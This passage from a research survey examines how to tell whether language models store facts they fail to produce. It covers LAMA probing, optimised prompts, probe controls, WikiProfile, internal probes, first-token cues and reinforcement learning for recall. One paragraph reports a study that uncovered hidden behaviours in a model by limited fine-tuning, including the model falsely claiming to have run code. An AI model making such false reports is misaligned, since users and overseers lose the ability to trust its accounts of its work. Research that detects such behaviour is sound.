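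The answer options in a multiple-choice test can also contain clues to the answer. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which language models generally beat chance when they saw only the options. The models may have memorized some of the questions or inferred the question from the options.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested whether correct answers from 16 open-weight models survived changes in wording, format, context or language. For questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had first answered correctly, they compared the model's internal state across different versions of each question. Where that state was relatively stable, the model answered 83.8 percent of further versions correctly, compared with 66.3 percent where it was less stable. In one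 example, a model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico, then placed it in Pakistan when the context changed. The model may have guessed the first time, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it the second time, but the study did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

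## Do optimised prompts reveal knowledge or add it?

Jiang and colleagues chose among readable templates they had mined or paraphrased. Two later methods, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, build a new prompt for each relation by training on known facts. On LAMA's T-REx facts, BERT-base scores 31.1 percent with hand-written templates, 42.2 percent with AutoPrompt and 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt. If BERT had already stored the extra answers, the higher scores are tighter lower bounds on its knowledge. But training may instead have put some of those answers into the prompts.

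### How AutoPrompt chooses words

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, using the same triggers for every subject of a relation. The triggers start as blanks, and a search replaces them one at a time with real tokens that make the right answers to the training facts more probable.

BERT has about 30,000 tokens to choose from, so running the model on every possible replacement would take too long. The search uses a shortcut. BERT represents each input token as a vector, and the gradient of the right answer's log probability gives the effect of a small change to that vector. Replacing a trigger's vector $v$ with another token's vector $w$ changes the log probability by roughly

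$$(w-v)^{\top}\,\nabla \log P(o \mid x)$$

where $o$ is the right answer and $x$ is the whole prompt. The part involving $v$ is the same for every candidate, so the search ranks tokens by $w^{\top}\nabla \log P(o \mid x)$ alone. It runs BERT on only the top few and keeps whichever works best on another batch of training facts. After many rounds, the final prompt is the one that did best on facts outside the training set.

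The results are mostly unreadable. For the genre of music that someone plays, one query was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ____".

Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts per relation for the search, none of them in LAMA. They also excluded proper nouns and correct answers from the triggers so that the search could not put common answers in the prompt. They concluded from the higher scores that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

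AutoPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 12 points on LAMA, but by 19 points on test facts from the same collection as the training facts. This is a reason to doubt that optimised prompts only reveal knowledge, since the larger gain would appear if training had fitted the prompts to the answers common in that collection. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

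### How OptiPrompt tunes vectors

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) introduced OptiPrompt and contains the main tests of whether such prompts add knowledge. An OptiPrompt prompt doesn't have to consist of real tokens. BERT-base turns every token into a vector of 768 numbers, and OptiPrompt adjusts those numbers directly, even if the resulting vectors match no word. A prompt with five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers.

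The researchers kept BERT's own parameters fixed and used gradient descent to find the prompt that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_r=-\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P(o\mid t_r(s))$$

where $D_r$ is the set of training facts for relation $r$, and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject $s$ filled in. The loss falls as BERT gives the right objects higher probability. Each relation had 800 training facts and another 200 for checking progress. OptiPrompt scored 47.6 percent when five vectors started from random values, and 48.6 percent when the vectors started as the words of LAMA's hand-written templates.

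The gains were uneven, as the table shows.

| Prompt | One-to-one (%) | Many-to-one (%) | Many-to-many (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

Both methods did worse than the hand-written templates on one-to-one relations. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that the searches missed them. But we would also expect this result if many of the gains on other relations came from predicting common answers, since a one-to-one relation has none. OptiPrompt didn't help with birthplaces either, scoring 20.6 percent compared with 21.1 for "[X] was born in ____".

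### What the training facts give away

The training and test facts do not overlap, but they share patterns. To find out how well these patterns predict the test facts, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple classifiers to the training facts and no other text.

The first always gave the most common training answer for a relation and scored 17.3 percent on LAMA. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also counted which words in subjects' names go with which answers. For a subject whose name has the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, it picks the object $o$ with the highest value of

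$$P(o\mid r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(o\mid w_i)$$

It scored 24.6 percent, not far below BERT-base with hand-written templates. It scored 59.6 percent on memberships, apparently by learning that organisations with "football" in their names belong to FIFA, and 62.0 percent on manufacturers, helped by names like "Chevrolet Impala".

AutoPrompt exploited such patterns. For the relation about positions people have held, its prompt contained the words "explorers", "voting", "municipal" and "consecrated". With this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every subject of that relation in LAMA and scored 27.2 percent, compared with 8.0 percent with the hand-written template. Five other AutoPrompt prompts produced one answer more than 95 percent of the time, such as "midfielder" for athletes' positions and "politician" for occupations. Shin and colleagues' ban on correct answers in prompts did not prevent this,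 because a word like "consecrated" can make "bishop" a likelier answer without naming it.

Even a small edit can have a similar effect. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts adds "a" to the hand-written "[X] has the position of ____". This raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, though "bishop" is correct for only 27.3 percent of the subjects.

Xu and colleagues found that if BERT-base always gave the answer that the prompt favours, it would score 5.2 percent on LAMA with hand-written templates, 13.5 percent with AutoPrompt and 16.5 percent with OptiPrompt.

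### Tuning prompts for an untrained network

Zhong and colleagues also replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and tuned prompts for the resulting network. This network had never learned from any text, so its right answers could come only from the prompt tuning.

On a slightly reduced set of LAMA questions, OptiPrompt scored 19.9 percent with the random network and 50.8 percent with the trained one. Nearly all the random network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. On questions about which languages people speak, however, the tuned prompt led the random network to answer "English" for some people and "French" for others, and it scored 25.3 percent.

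AutoPrompt scored zero with the random network, but this doesn't show that it learns nothing from its training facts, because the same method found the "bishop" prompt with the trained BERT. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a random network is harder to optimise, so this control may underestimate how much a prompt can learn.

If we use 19.9 percent as the guessing rate in the earlier formula, OptiPrompt's implied retrieved share is about 39 percent. Hand-written templates scored 30.6 percent on the same questions without any correction for guessing. The guessing rate would have to be about 29 percent to bring OptiPrompt's implied share down to that level. This suggests that OptiPrompt retrieves more stored facts than the templates do, but it isn't decisive, because a trained network may guess better than the random one.

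### Easy and hard facts

To see where the gains came from, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA's facts into 10,546 easy ones and 23,493 hard ones. They counted a fact as easy if at least one of three models could predict it after learning from the training facts. The three models were the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT fine-tuned after randomising all its parameters, and a BERT fine-tuned after randomising only its token vectors.

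| Prompt | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. For athletes' positions, it got all 397 easy facts right and all 555 hard ones wrong. Most of AutoPrompt's improvement therefore seems to come from its training facts. Some of the improvement may still be recall, because BERT may also have stored facts that a classifier can guess.

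OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. The gain on hard facts is the best evidence in the study that tuning can bring out facts BERT had already stored. For example, with OptiPrompt, BERT correctly predicted that the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King worked in Ottawa. It had predicted "Canada" with the hand-written template and "Montreal" with AutoPrompt.

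The results for individual relations complicate this conclusion. Religion, continent and citizenship account for about 3.4 of the 8.7 points, and their hand-written templates are poor questions. BERT completed "Snowdon is located in ____" with "Wales", which is true, but the answer in LAMA was "Europe". A prompt that shows the answer should be a continent is fairer, but it also makes a correct guess more likely, because there are only a few continents. For Snowdon, OptiPrompt produced "Antarctica", the most common training answer. Across the other 38 relations, the average gain on hard facts was about 5.7 points.

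Zhong and colleagues cautioned that the hard facts may still be predictable from the training facts in ways that their three models did not capture. The split also does not control for patterns that BERT learned before the tuning. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly gave Oslo as the city where Francis Hagerup worked. This counts as a hard fact, but BERT might have guessed Oslo because the name looks Norwegian. A score on the hard facts is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound on what BERT knows either.

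Xu and colleagues found that optimised prompts helped BERT-base much less on WIKI-UNI, where no answer is more common than another, than on LAMA. On LAMA, the model scored 37.1 percent with hand-written templates, 43.9 with AutoPrompt and 49.4 with OptiPrompt. On WIKI-UNI, it scored 20.0, 20.6 and 23.1. AutoPrompt's advantage over the templates almost disappeared, and OptiPrompt's shrank to about a quarter of its size on LAMA. WIKI-UNI may underestimate the improvement in recall, because a prompt that favours common answers is at a disadvantage there.

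These results suggest that OptiPrompt both learned from its training facts and retrieved more of what BERT had stored. How much each contributed is uncertain, so we can't say that BERT knew at least 48.6 percent of the facts.

### The debate over probing classifiers

Researchers had already faced this problem when studying what language models know about grammar. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors. A probe could succeed either because the vectors contained the information or because the probe had learned the task from its training examples.

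Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing each probe on a second task with meaningless labels. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

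They tested two kinds of probe on vectors from ELMo, one of the models in the original LAMA study. A simple linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on randomly assigned labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the neural network was much better at memorising arbitrary labels, its high score on the real task was weaker evidence about what ELMo's vectors encode.

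Shin and colleagues argued that prompting gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge, whereas a probe's extra parameters can produce false positives. This distinction is reasonable for a template written without training data, if we set aside guessing. It doesn't hold for AutoPrompt, whose search selects words by their results on training facts, or for OptiPrompt, which adds thousands of trained parameters.

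Researchers also disagree about the right control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random labels create an unnatural task. Under their scheme, "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The paper's alternative control removes information from the model's vectors and keeps the real labels. Zhong and colleagues took the idea for their random network from this control.

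Testing a prompt on a random model and testing it with random labels can give opposite results. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tuned vectors at the start of GPT-2's input so that it would label parts of speech. The method scored 94.3 percent with the trained model and 13.1 percent with a random one, barely above the 12.6 percent from always giving the most common label. By this control, the tuned vectors had learned almost nothing themselves. But when the researchers assigned each word a random part of speech, the trained model still reached 74.5 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the random model.

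The tuned vectors could evidently learn arbitrary labels, but only when attached to a trained model. Li and colleagues suggest that such vectors work by adjusting the model's existing internal representations, and that noise in a random network prevents this. This is a serious problem for interpreting OptiPrompt's 19.9 percent, because a prompt may learn more from its training facts when attached to a trained BERT than any experiment on a random BERT can reveal.

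### Light fine-tuning of larger models

The same question arises when researchers adjust a few parameters of a larger model, or use reinforcement learning to improve its recall, as in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still applies control probes, in this case to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

One approach is to test how little training is enough to improve a model's performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95 percent. So few parameters could hardly contain a complex ability, which suggests that the model already had it.

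That reasoning is less convincing for LAMA, where a common answer like "bishop" takes very few parameters to learn. On Zhong and colleagues' reduced question set, OptiPrompt achieved about 95 percent of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave over hand-written templates. But it also matched full fine-tuning on the random network, which had no stored knowledge to recover.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model gains from training instead of counting parameters. For $n$ training examples, their measure is

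$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum totals the model's loss on each training answer $y_i$ just before the model learns from it. The last term is the loss that the final model, $\theta^*$, would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is the useful information the model has absorbed. If the answers are random, the difference is about zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples.

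In experiments with this measure, *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, sometimes only a single example. But the measure would count a real pattern in LAMA's answers as useful information, because the pattern helps predict new facts. A small value on the measure wouldn't prove recall either, since learning the most common answer also takes little information. Donoway and colleagues add that models often learn the format of the answers first, which can look like learning the task. Many of LAMA's gains could include such an effect, as the religion and citizenship templates show.

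*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviour of interest with control behaviours. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely report having run code, but none that made it angrily insult users or recommend hard drugs. Kane's team trained the model on examples of all three behaviours, updating only 5 percent of a small set of added parameters. False reports of running code reached 64 percent of the level seen when all the added parameters were trained, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The difference disappeared when the team trained all the added parameters, and the model learned none of the behaviours when they trained too few.

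This experiment concerned behaviours rather than facts, but researchers could use a similar control for OptiPrompt. They could tune prompts on invented facts with the same common answers and name patterns as LAMA's, then test BERT on other invented facts. BERT could not have stored these facts, so its accuracy would show how well a trained model can score with a tuned prompt and no recall.

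## Do current models store facts that they fail to produce?

Tuned prompts could not show how many facts BERT had stored, because the tuning added information. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which researchers at Google and the Technion released in February 2026, avoids this problem by testing storage and recall with separate questions and no tuning. By that test, frontier models have stored nearly all the facts tested but fail to recall many of them when they answer without first writing out their reasoning.

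### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

The test, called WikiProfile, asks ten questions about each of its facts, which come from Wikipedia. One fact concerns a Scottish band, Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. The grade for a question $q$ is

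$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that avoid the question, count towards neither.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its parameters. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it, much as it did in training. In the other, it reads the same passage and is then asked directly for the bassist's name. The model answers both without reasoning.

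Four more questions leave out the passage. Two ask for the bassist of Love and Money, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in conversational wording. The other two name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

If $E_f$ is the pair of encoding questions for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the set of four questions without the passage, the definitions are

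$$\text{encoded: } g(q)>\tfrac12 \text{ for some } q\in E_f \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q)>\tfrac12 \text{ for every } q\in Q_f$$

The table shows the results for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoded (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Known with or without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
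| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Larger Gemma models encode many more facts than smaller ones, but a larger share of their errors are recall failures, in which the model has encoded the fact but still gets it wrong.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, but no more than 20 percent of the facts that failed the encoding test. We would expect this difference if reasoning helps a model find what it has stored, although facts that fail the encoding test are probably harder in other ways too.

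Reasoning could also help by making the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. To check this, the researchers looked at how consistently the models succeeded. Models trained to reason gave the right answer in more of the eight attempts when they reasoned, which extra variety can't explain. The researchers told the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to think step by step. The larger ones then produced at least one right answer more often but were less consistent, so their improvement looks more like extra guessing.

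### Rare facts and reversed questions

Kandpal and colleagues found that older models did badly on rare facts, probably in many cases because the models had never stored them. In the strongest recent models, the gap between common and rare facts comes mostly from recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6 percent of the common ones without reasoning, but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the common ones.

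Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 correctly answered both wordings of the direct question for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both wordings of the reversed question for 74 percent. Reasoning cut the difference from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any model and were easier for nine of the 13. The researchers conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that the models store the link in both directions.

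The multiple-choice results don't establish this. A question that names Bobby Paterson and offers Love and Money as an option includes both the bassist and the band. A model that has stored only the direction from band to bassist could check each band on the list and pick the one whose bassist was Paterson. These scores are therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store the two directions separately.

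### How the design affects the gap

In WikiProfile, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, and as known if it passes all four of the others. The researchers chose these thresholds because a single reproduction is evidence of storage, while reliable knowledge should survive rewording. But the difference in thresholds widens the gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any question about any fact, independently of the others, 99 percent of the facts would count as encoded and 66 percent as known. The gap would be 33 points even though no type of question was harder than any other.

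GPT-5's results depend a lot on the strict definition. It failed at least one of the four questions for about 35 percent of the facts it had encoded, but the separate figures for each direction imply that it had trouble in both directions for only about 8 percent. For most of the others, it passed both wordings in one direction and failed in the other. A test like LAMA asks for each fact in only one direction, so the most relevant figure is the 17 percent of encoded facts for which GPT-5 failed at least one wording of the direct question.

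The encoding test may also overestimate how much a model has stored. Its passages have a median length of about 100 words, and the surrounding details can help a model guess an answer it has not stored. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out answers that seemed easy to guess and by turning reasoning off. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3 percent of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most of the answers from the passages, but a stronger model could infer more. Testing the models on events after their training would show how often they can answer from the passage alone. *LUMOS* (2026) makes the broader criticism that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training.

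Several other design choices make little difference. Encoding stays close to saturation in the frontier models even if the pass mark rises from one half to 0.99. GPT-5 graded 4,160 answers as a check and agreed with Gemini on 98.2 percent of them. Reversed questions remained harder when the researchers included facts that had failed the encoding test. They also found no significant difference between formal and conversational wording in 104 comparisons. However, those comparisons were between overall pass rates, and Faghih and colleagues showed that many individual answers can change with the wording while the average stays steady.

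A more serious limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers value as training text, so models are more likely to have stored them than most other facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* instead uses web pages that a common quality filter would remove from training data, and it tests models from mid-2026. Each of its 1,094 questions has at least two published answers that conflict, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's birth. The three strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed on 2 to 3 percent of the questions, but they gave every verified answer on only about half.

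This suggests that strong models store a lot from outside the best-known sources. But the researchers kept a question only if an authoritative source such as Wikipedia also supported each answer, so the facts are less obscure than the pages they came from. The test also can't show whether a model that gave only one of two birth dates had never stored the other or had left it out.

### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

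WikiProfile infers what models store from what they write. Another method reads it from their internal state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing.

They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method $S$ ranks these candidates. If $A$ is the set of correct answers and $B$ the set of wrong ones, the model's knowledge for a question $q$ is

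$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}[S(q,a)>S(q,b)]$$

This is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The researchers calculated it using three scores from the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They compared these with an internal score from a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state after the model processes the question and a candidate answer.

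For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs by the probability of writing it, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the probe. Gemma never wrote the official answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

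The probe beat the best output score for every model and relation, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama, because asking Llama to check an answer already revealed most of what the probe could detect. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once.

Zhong and colleagues' objection to tuned prompts applies here too, since the probe learned from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on facts other than those they tested, so it could not have memorized the answers. They mostly used questions that the model could answer, with the model's preferred answer as the correct example and a less likely one as the wrong example. A probe that had learned only to favour likely answers would give a low rank to an answer that the model never produces.

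Luck is harder to rule out for the 9 percent. If a model has given ten different wrong answers, a random ranking will put the correct one first one time in eleven. A thousand samples probably produce far more than ten different wrong answers to most questions about spouses or authors, but fewer when the model is confidently wrong. The probe might also detect that a name suits the question, which is easier than recalling the name. These results are strong evidence that models can recognize answers they don't produce, but weaker evidence that they have stored each of those facts.

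A similar gap appears in a task that doesn't involve memory for facts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, so it scored exactly 50 percent. A probe of its internal state classified 89.8 percent of the same questions correctly.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

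People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They started each response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it, excluding questions whose whole answer is a single token. The prompts contained five solved examples, so the baseline scores are not zero-shot.

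Supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English trivia questions. For all but the three weakest models, the figure was 40 to 50 percent, and it did not fall as models got larger. Supplying a random token instead lowered accuracy in every model. The correct token helped less in Russian and Arabic, where it is often a single letter and reveals less of the answer.

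A correct first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known the answer. Sok and colleagues tested whether the model was guessing this way, using questions for which the correct first token was not among its likely choices. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and gave each question its own correct first token and its partner's. Both tokens had similar probabilities before the test. If the model were only guessing from the clue, it should continue "P" and the partner's "L" with equal confidence.

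The four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one for 60 to 67 percent of the questions, compared with 50 percent by chance. Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.1 percent of the questions correctly when given the correct start, and 25.3 percent when the researchers used whichever start it continued more confidently. Choosing a start at random would have given about 15 percent, because the wrong start almost never led to a right answer.

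The models therefore seem to recognize many correct starts that they would not have chosen. But their preference for the correct starts is modest, so some of the corrected errors are probably lucky guesses from the clue. The models also can't easily use this ability by themselves. When Llama tried 36 possible first characters, about two thirds of the questions had at least one start that led to the right answer, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer.

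Models may fail to produce some facts partly because the probability of the right answer is split among its different forms. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models often give the correct answer a substantial probability, spread over several wordings, and then write a wrong answer. Such errors become more common as models grow. In an early example from BERT-large, "dogs" and "dog" competed for the top rank although they were forms of the same answer.

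### Training a model to recall

If a model has stored facts that it rarely produces, training on some facts might help it recall others. *Beyond Reasoning* tests this with reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model gives several answers without reasoning, another model grades them, and training makes the right answers more likely relative to the wrong ones. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. The table shows accuracy before and after training on four sets of questions.

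| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | OLMo 2 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain was about 27 percent. Qwen2.5 72B gained 15 points on Natural Questions, so the effect is not limited to small models.

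Reinforcement learning could improve scores partly by teaching the model which answers are common, as OptiPrompt did. Two results count against this as the main explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the training questions and their correct answers, which could teach the same patterns, left Llama at 29.5 percent on Natural Questions. The gains from reinforcement learning also carried over between tests with different kinds of questions, except for SimpleQA.

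Before training, the models could usually produce the right answer if given enough attempts. After training, one or two attempts were about as likely to include a right answer as 16 to 32 attempts had been before. With 256 attempts, the untrained models almost matched the trained ones. Training seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give right answers they could already produce, though 256 attempts also give a model many chances to guess correctly.

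Some of the improvement may come from the marking. The researchers compared the marking model with human judges on 200 answers. They agreed 89 percent of the time before training and 95 percent after. The marking model never accepted an answer that people rejected, so it must have wrongly rejected about 11 percent of the sampled answers before training and 5 percent after. If that small sample is typical, about six points of the measured gain came from answers that were easier to mark as correct.

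### How reasoning helps with simple facts

It is obvious why reasoning helps with a mathematics problem, but less clear why it should help a model recall the year in which someone received an award. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and test, and the gain often increased as $k$ grew towards 100. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$.

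The gains don't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into steps, since about 90 percent of the questions in that test need only one fact, and the more complex ones benefited no more than the rest. The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy with a single answer rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the additional computation seems to help even when the text is meaningless. On SimpleQA, however, repeating the sentence beyond about 2,000 tokens began to lower accuracy.

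The content of the reasoning also matters, especially over many attempts. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, switched reasoning off, and added the rest to the question. This worked much better than adding meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but named him when the prompt included the list of earlier kings that Gemini had produced. The list may have helped by ruling out wrong answers, which is closer to inference than to recall.

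Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When every fact that Gemini mentioned was true, its final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time on SimpleQA and 71.1 percent on EntityQuestions. When at least one fact was false, the figures were 26.4 and 32.2 percent. Harder questions produce more errors in both the facts and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

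Models may not yet reason in the way that most helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models did better on factual questions when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning improved their recall further.

### Recall lost in fine-tuning

A model can also stop producing facts that it used to produce. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical exam questions with the correct option and an explanation. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent. On a smaller set that tested the same facts in two formats, accuracy fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent when the model had to write the answer, but barely changed when it could choose from a list.

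Most of the apparent loss after fine-tuning was a change in how the model wrote its answers, rather than stored knowledge that it could no longer reach. The scores require an exact match with a listed answer. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, and classified 77.3 percent of the failures as problems of format or length. When they added four solved examples to the prompt, the model answered 90 percent of the 300 correctly. Hua and colleagues found that differences in how models write their answers also explain much of the sensitivity to wording.

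The other failures included wrong names, so the marking does not explain all of them. The same fine-tuning also lowered some multiple-choice scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 64.8 to 49.0 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The researchers reduced the damage by also training the model to keep its original next-word probabilities on Wikipedia text. With this addition, Llama scored 51.6 percent on TriviaQA, still well below its original score.

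### Where the methods agree, and what they leave unrecovered

The methods often recover the same facts. Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 16 times with reasoning and no clue. At least one attempt was right for 77 percent of the questions that the model had missed at first but got right when given the first token, compared with 59 percent of all the questions it had missed. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. Some of this overlap could come from answers that are easy to guess with either method.

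Recovery is also most likely when the model already gives the right answer a noticeable probability. Supplying the first token corrected about two thirds of the errors in which that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand. Similarly, reinforcement learning corrected about 52 percent of the errors for which the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier attempts, but only 6 to 13 percent of those for which it had never appeared. A model that changes its answer will sometimes be right by luck, so even the 6 to 13 percent may overstate how many facts were recovered.

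Each method still fails on many facts. With reasoning, GPT-5 still had recall failures on 12.2 percent of the facts in WikiProfile, and it failed both the encoding test and the questions with reasoning on another 4.0 percent. The first-token clue left at least half of each model's errors uncorrected. Reinforcement learning barely improved accuracy on SimpleQA, where the models had started at about 4 or 5 percent. None of these studies applied all the methods to the same facts, so we don't know which facts every method would miss. They are probably mostly obscure facts that the model almost never answers correctly, however often it tries.

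## What would show that a model does not know something?

Researchers have reworded questions, prompted models to reason, given them clues and trained them further, and models still fail on some facts. These failures don't prove that the models never stored the facts. A defender of the lower-bound argument can always reply that another prompt might have worked, since nobody can try them all. A critic can object that this makes the argument irrefutable. If no failure could count as evidence that a model doesn't know a fact, we learn very little from the claim that it may know more than it shows.

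How strong this objection is depends on what counts as knowing. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that one successful wording is enough under Petroni and colleagues' approach. They describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. This model knows the capital if one success is enough, but not if it must succeed under every fair rewording.

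Let $S_t$ again be the set of facts that a model gets right with wording $t$. For any wording,

$$\bigcap_{t'} S_{t'} \;\subseteq\; S_t \;\subseteq\; \bigcup_{t'} S_{t'}$$

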